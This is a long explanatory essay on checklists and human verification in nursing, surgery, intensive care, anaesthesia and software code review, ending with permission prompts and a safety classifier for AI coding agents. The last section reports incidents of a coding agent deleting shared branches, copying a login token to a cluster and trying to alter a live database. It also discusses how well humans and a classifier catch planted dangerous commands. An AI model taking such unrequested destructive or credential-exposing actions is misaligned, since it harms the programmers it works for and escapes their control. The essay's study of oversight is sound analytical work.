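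If two people do check, Nakata wants them to have different jobs. One goes through the list and the other asks sceptical questions, such as why the light went on at nine and not at eight. He describes a practice on steam locomotives in which the driver needed a token to enter a section of track. The assistant took the token from the station and asked the driver what shape of hole it should have. The driver answered from his timetable without seeing the token, so the two men compared separate sources. Two nurses could check a prescribed dose in the same way. One would hold the prescription and ask the other, who knew only the drug and the child's weight, what the dose should be. A wrong prescription would then show up as a disagreement.

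Nakata also wants the signal for a check not to depend on the task before it. If finishing a task is the cue to check it, a worker who forgets the task also forgets the check. A Japanese food factory whose workers kept forgetting checks began doing them on the hour. Another option is to have everybody stop at a set point and check each other's work, so that nobody checks their own. Both options interrupt the work or make people wait.

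Unpredictable questions take longer than ticking boxes, and pairs need training in the sceptical role, so Nakata reserves that method for the most critical jobs. He gives examples instead of error rates because he thinks the effect of these techniques is too hard to estimate. White and colleagues' experiment gives his advice some indirect support. Nurses did best where they had to copy values from the pump, but they still missed 10 to 20% of the wrong settings. Wrong settings may also have been the easiest errors to find.

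## Short and long checklists in surgery and intensive care

Hospital checklists vary in length far more than the two forms for chemotherapy pumps did. A well-known checklist for central lines covers five practices, the World Health Organization (WHO) checklist for surgery has 19 items, and a Dutch set that follows surgical patients from admission to discharge has about 100. When the WHO results came out in 2009, Gawande, one of the researchers, said such lists must be "short, extremely simple", according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*. If checklists worked because they were short, the Dutch set should have been the least effective.

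### Five practices for central lines

A central line is a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria that enter the blood along it can kill the patient. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) describe asking intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to adopt five practices: wash hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the line in the groin if possible, and remove lines the patient no longer needs. Staff used a checklist during insertion and stopped any colleague who broke the rules, except in an emergency.

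The units counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days. A catheter-day is one day with a catheter in place for one patient. Across 103 units, the median rate fell from 2.7 to 0 within three months. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

A fall this large and lasting is probably real, but the checklist was only one of several changes. The project also trained team leaders, put the supplies on a single cart, reported infection rates to staff and ran a wider programme on safety culture. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals had chlorhexidine in their central-line kits at the start, but 43 stocked it on their carts six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives.

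Pronovost and colleagues had no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the change, although the 53 units with complete data showed a similar improvement. The researchers also lacked the money to watch staff insert lines, so they don't know how often staff followed the five practices. Their results can't show how much the checklist contributed or whether a 15-item list would have done worse.

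### Nineteen items around an operation

A surgical team using the WHO checklist stops three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Many items are verification, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, or counting the sponges. Other items involve sharing information. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose.

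*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed 3,733 patients before and 3,955 patients after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study had no comparison hospitals. Each local team also learned where its hospital was falling short before introducing the checklist, and people may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect).

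The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, so 43% still missed at least one, even in a closely managed study.

The results from individual hospitals make it hard to say how the list worked. At one, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so a single item may explain most of the improvement. At another, staff took all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the list was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something the researchers didn't measure must have changed there, perhaps the team briefings or something unrelated to the list.

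### A hundred items from admission to discharge

Complications often start outside the operating room, for example when nobody orders blood or a patient goes home without instructions. The Surgical Patient Safety System (SURPASS) covers the whole hospital stay. According to HealthDay's *Hospital Checklists Reduce Surgical Complications, Deaths* (2010), it has 11 checklists with about 100 items in total.

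*Effects of a Safety Checklist on Surgical Patient Outcomes* (Jenkins, 2011) describes the main Dutch study, which compared outcomes before and after six hospitals introduced SURPASS. Complications per 100 patients fell from 27.3 to 16.7, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Outcomes did not change in five comparison hospitals over the same period, so a general improvement in surgery is an unlikely explanation. However, the hospitals were not randomised, and those willing to adopt a 100-item checklist may have been unusually keen to improve.

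| | Central-line practices | WHO checklist | SURPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 5 | 19 | About 100 |
| Average per list or pause | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Hospitals that made the change | 67 | 8 | 6 |
| Comparison hospitals | None | None | 5 |
| Main result | Mean infections per 1,000 catheter-days: 7.7 to 1.4 | Patients with a complication: 11.0% to 7.0% | Patients with a complication: 15.4% to 10.6% |
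| Deaths | Not an outcome | 1.5% to 0.8% | 1.5% to 0.8% |

Deaths fell by the same amount with the 19-item WHO checklist as with the 100-item Dutch one, but this doesn't show that length makes no difference, because the studies differed in other ways. In the WHO study's four hospitals in poorer countries, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In its four hospitals in richer countries, which are more like the Dutch hospitals, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The studies also counted complications differently, and the checklists differ in content, in who runs them and in how much training came with them.

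SURPASS has five times as many items as the WHO list and did at least as well in its main study, which counts against a simple rule that long checklists fail. But no single person works through all 100 items. Different staff complete the 11 lists at different points in the patient's stay, and each list has about nine items on average, which is short by the nuclear handbook's standard. The designers greatly increased coverage while adding only a little to the length of each check.

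### Adding the long list to the short one

Storesund, Haugen and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing length directly in *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*. At a Norwegian hospital, they kept the WHO list and added, one department at a time, the SURPASS lists used before and after surgery. They compared 3,892 operations before the change with 5,117 after it.

Before any adjustment, the share of operations with a complication was higher with the longer system, rising from 14.7% to 16.5%. But the mix of patients had also changed, with neurosurgery rising from 16% to 37% of operations and gynaecology falling from 37% to 12%. After adjusting for this and other differences, Storesund and colleagues estimated that the odds of a complication fell by 27% (95% interval 2% to 46%). They found no significant change in deaths. This is fairly weak evidence for the extra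 lists, because the adjustment reversed the direction of the result and may not be right. Storesund and colleagues report that a smaller study in India, *Effect of Comprehensive Surgical Safety System on Patients’ Outcome*, also found fewer complications with SURPASS.

Staff completed all five preoperative checklists in only 5.6% of operations. On average, they completed 2.8 of the five, or 56%. If each checklist independently had a 56% chance of completion, the compounding formula would predict all five in about 5.7% of operations. The close match is partly luck, since some checklists were surely easier to complete than others, but it shows how a system of short checklists can have a moderate completion rate at every stage and still leave nearly every patient with at least one incomplete.

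This happened in departments that the researchers had invited partly because they used the WHO list well, and where managers received regular reports on completion. The share of operations with a fully completed WHO list also fell, from 73% to 66%. The new lists may have taken attention away from the WHO list, or neurosurgical teams may complete it less often. Without completion rates for each specialty, it is impossible to tell which.

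### Ontario and two randomised trials

In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, but the change was not significant (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The complication rate changed little, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

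Among patients in the second period, the old death rate would have meant about 755 deaths, and the new rate implies about 690. If the checklist had cut deaths in the same proportion as in the WHO study, there would have been about 400. Ontario's data are hard to reconcile with an effect that large, but they are consistent with a reduction of up to 20%, which would still save many lives. The data are weaker evidence on complications, because Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which miss some complications.

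*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* reports a partly randomised trial, unlike the Ontario and WHO studies, which were not randomised. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced a 20-item version of the checklist to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the second figure covers only operations in which staff used all three parts of the checklist. Across all operations after the change, the rate was about 12.4%, still a large improvement. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. With only five specialties to put in order, randomisation could not balance the groups well, and orthopaedics made up 33% of operations before the change and 55% after.

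The Brazilian CHECKLIST-ICU trial, published in 2016, was a much larger randomised test of a different checklist. It assigned 118 intensive care units either to continue usual care or to use a short checklist on daily rounds, set goals for each patient and have someone prompt the doctors about anything outstanding. About 33% of patients in the checklist units died in hospital within 60 days, compared with 35% in the usual-care units. After adjustment there was no difference (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.26).

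Staff in the checklist units changed some practices, such as using lighter sedation and gentler ventilator settings more often. So a checklist can improve care without measurably reducing deaths, perhaps because most deaths in intensive care come from illnesses that no checklist would prevent. Death is the outcome that matters most to patients, but death rates are a poor measure of whether a check catches errors.

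### Recorded and observed completion

Defenders of the surgical checklist reply that Ontario's hospitals adopted it badly. The province did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some educational programme. They can point to South Carolina, where deaths after surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that finished a voluntary programme. Infection Control Today's *South Carolina Hospitals See Major Drop* (2017) quotes Haynes, who also led that study, as saying it showed what the list can do "when done right". But hospitals that volunteer and then finish a programme are probably better run than those that drop out, and might have improved anyway.

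Ontario's own figures seem to contradict the reply, since hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The accuracy of those reports depends on the person filling in the form, and researchers have since used video to check how accurate such reports are.

Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, studied the pause before the first cut in 212 blood-vessel procedures at one centre. On average, the teams' records showed 95.5% of the checklist items as completed, but videos showed only 46.8%. The typical team recorded 15 items as completed but did only seven, which is close to rubber-stamping. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the pause and less thorough when they did.

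*Does the surgical safety checklist need a co-pilot*, a Danish study of 45 planned gynaecological operations in a single room, found much better practice. The compliance score from video was 100% for the first two pauses and 80% for the last. Even so, an average of only 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing to take part. A study at several institutions, *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (2024), found that teams often left out many items before the cut and in the discussion afterwards. Checklists are also likely to be used best in planned operations. In *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a recent audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, staff had not filled in the list for 38% of emergency operations.

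These studies make the defenders' reply plausible, since 98% compliance on paper could hide a lot of poor practice, but they don't establish it, because nobody filmed operations in Ontario. The reply could also be used to explain away any disappointing result, so it needs to be tested. If it is right, patients should at least do better where teams really complete the list, and the evidence for that is weak. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose list was fully completed, with no improvement among the rest. They suspect selection explains much of the difference, because staff rushing a dying patient into surgery have less time for forms. They also found that early adopters in Ontario, who were presumably keener, didn't get better results.

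PSNet's *Checklists* (2019), a guide from a US government patient-safety site, sides with defenders of checklists in attributing disappointing results partly to hospitals that introduce a list without preparing staff or monitoring its use. It also says that checklists are better suited to preventing slips, such as forgetting a routine step, than errors of judgement. *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* offers some support for trying again. After two hospitals redesigned and relaunched the list, staff completed more items and did them more faithfully. The finding that patients also did better came from an exploratory analysis.

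Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Transforming surgical care and safety*, a 2025 review of the WHO checklist in poorer countries, is favourable, but it is a narrative review and doesn't combine the studies into an estimate. Yoong, Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *How We Really WHO*, were still investigating the worry that the pause had become a "tickbox" exercise. Poor use matters when deciding whether to make a checklist compulsory, because the rule would also apply to hospitals that use the checklist badly.

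### Crisis checklists

Surgical teams also have checklists for emergencies, as airline crews do. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested them in a randomised trial. Seventeen operating-room teams faced 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest or severe bleeding, with checklists available in about half. Teams missed 6% of critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

If a crisis had ten critical steps and teams missed each one independently, a team would complete all ten 54% of the time with a list and 7% of the time without one. The effect is large, and the comparison is much cleaner than a before-and-after study because the same teams worked under both conditions. But no real patient was at risk, and the trial measured only whether people took the steps on the lists. The trial is good evidence that reading a list reduces omissions in a crisis. However, the teams used the lists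 to do the work, not to verify it, and the trial did not compare long lists with short ones.

### Checking the anaesthetic machine

Before an operation, someone checks that the anaesthetic machine delivers oxygen, doesn't leak and has a working ventilator. This task is purely verification, and researchers can test how well people do it by planting faults in the machine, rather than inferring this from patient deaths.

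Buffington and colleagues (1984) set up an anaesthetic machine with five faults at a meeting of anaesthetists and invited 190 people to check it. The participants found an average of 2.2 faults. About 3% found all five, and 7% found none.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a detailed checklist for anaesthesia machines in 1986. March and Crowley (1991) compared it with anaesthetists' own ways of checking, using planted faults, and found that the checklist did not improve detection overall. Some anaesthetists probably followed the steps without understanding what a fault would look like, since a checklist can tell people to test a valve without teaching them how. The FDA issued a simpler version in 1993, with 14 numbered items, many of which contained several steps. March and Crowley tested the older list, so their result is only indirect evidence about the newer one.

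Larson and colleagues (2007) planted five faults and found that people with more than seven years' experience detected an average of 2.3, while newer staff detected about 3.7. The more experienced staff may have trained on simpler machines, or they may have stopped expecting faults after years of finding none. The second explanation would also fit the experienced surgeons who skipped the pause before the incision.

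In 2008 the American Society of Anesthesiologists replaced the single FDA list with guidance for hospitals to write their own. Machines had become too different for one set of instructions, and many people did not understand the FDA list or use it reliably. The new guidance has 15 items, no fewer than the FDA list, but it allows trained technicians to do many of the checks and automatic tests to cover some. All 15 items are due once a day, but only about half need repeating before each patient.

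## Checklists, size of change and AI-written code in software review

Programmers on a team check each other's work through code review. One programmer proposes a change, known as a pull request, and a review tool shows the old and new lines side by side. A colleague reads them, comments on anything that looks wrong, and either approves the change or objects. After approval, the programmer merges the change into the shared code.

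Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but the new code tests whether the total is greater than 50. The code runs normally, and only customers who spend exactly £50 get the wrong price. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the code with the delivery rule. Most reviewers do this without a checklist, so the amount of work depends mainly on the length and complexity of the change.

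### How many items people will use

Rousey and Sharma (2007), in *Is Less More When Using and Creating Checklists?*, asked how many checklist items people will use when they evaluate a screen interface. They had found no earlier research on checklist length. In their study, 20 people with no experience of such evaluations each reviewed two websites with two of four checklists, which ranged from 25 to 300 items.

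People using the shorter lists missed usability problems, and people using the longer ones gave up. The study shows both sides of the trade-off between coverage and attention, but it is too small to identify the best length. If the trials were split evenly among the four lists, each had only ten, and the presentation gives no counts of problems found or lists abandoned. The questions on the longer lists were also more specific, so length was not the only difference.

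Rousey and Sharma proposed a checklist in which people first answer questions about the site, such as whether it has a menu or input forms, and then see only the items that apply. This would shorten the list without reducing coverage, as long as they answer the opening questions correctly.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a similar idea in code review. They planted two security flaws in 160 lines of code. One flaw wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. They randomly assigned 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, to four groups. One group reviewed the code without further instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems. Of these three, one also got a 22-item checklist, and another got only the seven items that applied to this code.

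| | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method | Share of all flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 | 7 | 12% |
| Instruction only | 41 | 19 | 25 | 54% |
| Instruction and 22 items | 35 | 16 | 20 | 51% |
| Instruction and 7 items | 41 | 19 | 28 | 57% |

The instruction raised the share of flaws found about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues report that it made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. One reviewer without the instruction said they had concentrated on structure and readability. The effect might fade if every review came with the same instruction. Reviewers looking for security flaws may also miss other kinds of error, which the experiment did not test.

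Neither checklist improved significantly on the instruction alone. The two lists are unusually easy to compare because both covered the planted flaws, so the longer one differed mainly in having 15 more items. Reviewers found slightly more flaws with the shorter list, but the difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of length. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 didn't finish it. If more people quit when they got the longer list, the results would understate its disadvantage.

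The experiment also couldn't show what a short list leaves out, because the researchers knew which flaws were in the code when they chose the seven items. They started from a 78-item checklist published by the security organisation OWASP. A team that cut it to seven items without knowing which flaws the code contained would probably lose a lot of coverage.

Other studies have found little benefit from checklists in software review. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference in defects found, effort or false alarms, and cites earlier experiments with similar results. More recently, *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* compared four kinds of support for students reviewing each other's programs, and found no significant difference in how well the students judged whether a program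 was correct.

### Guiding the reviewer step by step

A checklist can also show reviewers where to look. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary review with two versions of an 18-item checklist. The plain version listed all the items beside the code. The guided version highlighted one piece of code at a time, showed only the items that applied to it, and required the reviewer to tick them before moving on.

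The researchers hired 70 professional programmers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. Each reviewed a small change of 31 lines with three defects and two larger ones, change A (490 lines, nine defects) and change B (233 lines, ten defects).

| Mean share of defects found | Ordinary review | Checklist | Guided checklist | All reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
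| Change A | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Change B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Mean time for all three | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes | 59 minutes |

On each change, the median reviewer in every group found no defects. The best result in the table, 20%, amounts to nine defects found by 15 people. On the small change, reviewers using the guided checklist did significantly better than those doing ordinary review, but the difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for stress, review time and other factors. The plain checklist seemed to help on change B, though mostly by a lenient statistical threshold. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues report no strong relationship between guidance and performance.

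The reviews were probably too hard for these participants. Nearly three quarters did not regularly review code, most had never used the program in question, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. They also did poorly on questions about what the code did. A checklist item such as "does this loop end correctly?" helps little if the reviewer doesn't understand the loop. The FDA's anaesthetic checklist probably had the same problem.

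The researchers expected guidance to help by reducing cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on working memory. Participants rated this load after each review. The plain checklist lowered it on change B, but on the small change the reviewers who reported a higher load found more defects, perhaps because they tried harder.

Reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in change B than in change A, although B had fewer than half as many lines. B's code had more branches, and its edits were spread over more places. This fits the idea that complexity matters more than length, but the defects in the two changes also differed, and some may have been harder to see.

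### Size of the change and speed of reading

Most figures on reading speed come from the formal inspections that teams held before the current style of code review. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several of these figures, including Russell's from 1991. The last two columns below apply his rates to 750 lines of code.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour | Time for 750 lines | Errors found in 750 lines |
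|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5 hours | 28 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 11 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 1 hour | 6 |

Fast readers found about as many errors per hour as slow readers but missed many more. A manager who counted errors found per hour would therefore see no problem with reading five times as fast. Reading speed may affect missed errors less than it appears to, because people probably read easy code faster and easy code probably has fewer errors.

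Older evidence on the size of a change is weaker. The same guide cites a 1994 report that inspectors found 72% more errors when the modules were smaller, but adds that nobody had varied module size in systematic experiments. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a later experiment in which larger, more complex changes hurt reviewers' performance. Reviewers with more working memory were also better at finding defects that involved several separate parts of the code. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) summarises research suggesting that changes to many files often exceed what a reviewer can hold in mind.

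AI reviewers also do worse on large changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people had found at some point. The odds of detecting the bug were 41% lower in a change one standard deviation larger than average (on a logarithmic scale). A model that found half of the bugs in average changes would find about 37% in these larger ones. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as program code, tests and configuration.

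Software doesn't get tired or bored, so fatigue probably isn't the only reason that reviewers miss bugs in large changes. A larger change has more places to look and more connections to follow. But the results are correlations, and Yang and colleagues counted a bug as found only if it appeared in the model's first five comments. In a large change, more of those comments may have been about other problems.

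### Twice as many changes per reviewer

AI tools have made writing code much faster, so people have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling productivity, measured by merged changes per engineer, within a year. Developers could use AI coding tools without spending limits, and by the end of the study period the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

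Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase, and the paper's main estimate of the effect of using AI tools is a 1.46-fold increase. Reviewers had to handle the full increase whatever its cause. The company's total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

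The company responded mainly by reviewing a smaller share of changes by hand. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining the human figures with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 changes the company used to handle:

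| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number they approved without comment roughly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A careful reviewer may approve a change silently because they found nothing wrong. But if reviewers had examined the extra changes as carefully as the old ones, the median reviewer would probably have commented on more changes too. This looks like review overload, in which more changes arrive than reviewers can examine carefully enough.

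AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge or close, and drew about 9% more comments, than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The 20% is a difference in elapsed time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Changes that received written comments waited longer as well. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge and still took about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

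This is one company that pushes AI unusually hard, but there are signs of limited review elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80% of changes with no sign of AI use had a formal review by another person. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may explain it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, though only about 50% of their changes had such a review even before these tools were in use.

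*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Such changes got faster approval and less scrutiny when they came from people who did not own the code than when they came from core members. One would expect the reverse, since non-owners presumably know less about the code.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

If reviewers at He and colleagues' company were overloaded, more bad code should have got through. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, are a common sign of this, but their share of all changes declined slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. It is a weak measure of quality because a lenient reviewer merges bad changes as readily as good ones.

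The revert rate depends on how many errors programmers make, how many of those errors review catches, and how many of the rest somebody notices and undoes, so a fall in one can offset a change in another. In the invented example below, review gets much worse in two ways, but the revert rate stays at 2%.

| Per 100 changes | Before | Fewer errors, weaker review | Same errors, weaker review, fewer noticed |
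|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a serious error | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Caught in review | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Merged with the error | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Noticed and reverted | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the middle column, review catches 20% of errors instead of 60%, but no more errors reach users because the AI tools write better code. In the last column, twice as many errors reach users. The revert rate can't be used to tell these two cases apart, or to tell either from no change.

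Teams also often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it. At this company, the number of bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. This could mean that more errors were getting through, or that developers had more time to fix old ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's records of reported bugs. They found that developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they counted only fixes by the same author within two weeks, and couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the earlier change.

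He and colleagues reasonably treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company could test whether review still catches errors by planting some, as researchers have done with anaesthetic machines and infusion pumps, or by having experts re-examine a random sample of approved changes.

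### Letting AI review first

AI can take on some of the reviewing and is improving quickly. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best model available in February 2026 found 47.7% of the known bugs, and the best in July found 71.9%, for about $3 per change. The July model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had let through.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% was built into the test, because half of the bugs were ones people had already found. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the model caught. This assumes that people would still find every bug they found before, even with the AI's comments in front of them. Social loafing could make that assumption too optimistic. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has ever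 noticed.

Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study of expert developers that suggests a smaller benefit. With AI-written reviews, the developers found more minor problems, but they did not find additional serious ones or finish sooner. They seem to have focused on what the AI had flagged. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of 4,335 changes at a company, where developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close changes.

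False alarms also add to the reviewer's work. The best model made about six comments per change, and Yang and colleagues scored only whether one of them matched the known bug. Somebody has to check whether the others are right. If people reviewed the code before seeing the AI's comments, the two checks would be more independent, but this would save no human time.

### Smaller changes and selective review

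Asking for smaller changes seems sensible, given the evidence on size. Splitting a change that mixes unrelated work makes each part simpler, and reviewers still check all of the work. But splitting related work could hide an error that depends on two parts together, especially if different people review them. Yang and colleagues compared changes of different sizes and did not test splitting the same change, so the benefit of splitting is an inference.

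Another option is to have people review only risky changes. Yang and colleagues advise putting more human and automated effort into complex changes. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. Neither paper tested whether focusing people's attention this way catches more errors than spreading it evenly.

Selective review shortens the reviewer's queue just as cutting items shortens a checklist, but in both cases people miss errors in whatever is left out. Suppose reviewers find 50% of errors when they read every change, and 80% of the errors in the riskiest third when they read only that third. Leaving aside what the AI catches, the riskiest third must contain at least 62.5% of all errors for reviewers to find as many as before.

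Size alone may be a poor way to choose that third. In Yang and colleagues' test, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. In the two large company codebases they tested, only 23% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and the models did much worse on the company code. A rule based on size would classify a ten-line change as safe even if it broke another part of the system, and the AI reviewer would also be more likely to miss the bug.

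## Permission prompts from AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that carries out programming tasks with little supervision. Given an instruction such as "clean up the old branches", it reads files, writes code and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Code review doesn't protect against some of these commands, because a command can delete a database or publish a password without changing the code. Many agents therefore pause before a risky command and prompt the programmer to approve or reject it.

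Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of risky actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, from the company's incident log. The agent has deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

When a permission prompt appears, the programmer has one thing to check, which is whether the command does what they asked and nothing harmful. The load comes from repetition, since a programmer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". After repeated prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is usually called approval fatigue.

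A prompt with only one item can still be complex to verify. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, so a programmer has to read the file to verify it. In the paper's analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, problems with user review contributed to 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

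### One planted command per tester

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each command, would replace most permission prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

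Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
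| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The table also shows that a person would add little as a second check. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5%), so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

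Testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may well explain the drop, but each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, so they may be over-represented in the later group unless the experiment controlled for that. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because about 83% did so even when the command came early.

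### What the 13.6% can support

Anthropic was justifying a product change, so it had an interest in showing a large gap between people and its classifier. The testers also had nothing to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably look more carefully, though it's hard to say how much more.

The instructions may matter as much as the stakes. The testers did not know to look for dangerous commands, whereas the classifier is designed to do so. Telling reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference in the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues. That task was quite different, but a one-sentence instruction might have raised the testers' 13.6% considerably. A real permission prompt is arguably such an instruction, at least for people who still read it as a question about safety.

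Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they rejected 13.6%, their sensitivity was zero, which is no better than guessing.

The classifier may also do worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. In an earlier account of the system, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic also acknowledged that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people are that careful, though some may be.

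There seems to be no independent replication yet. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

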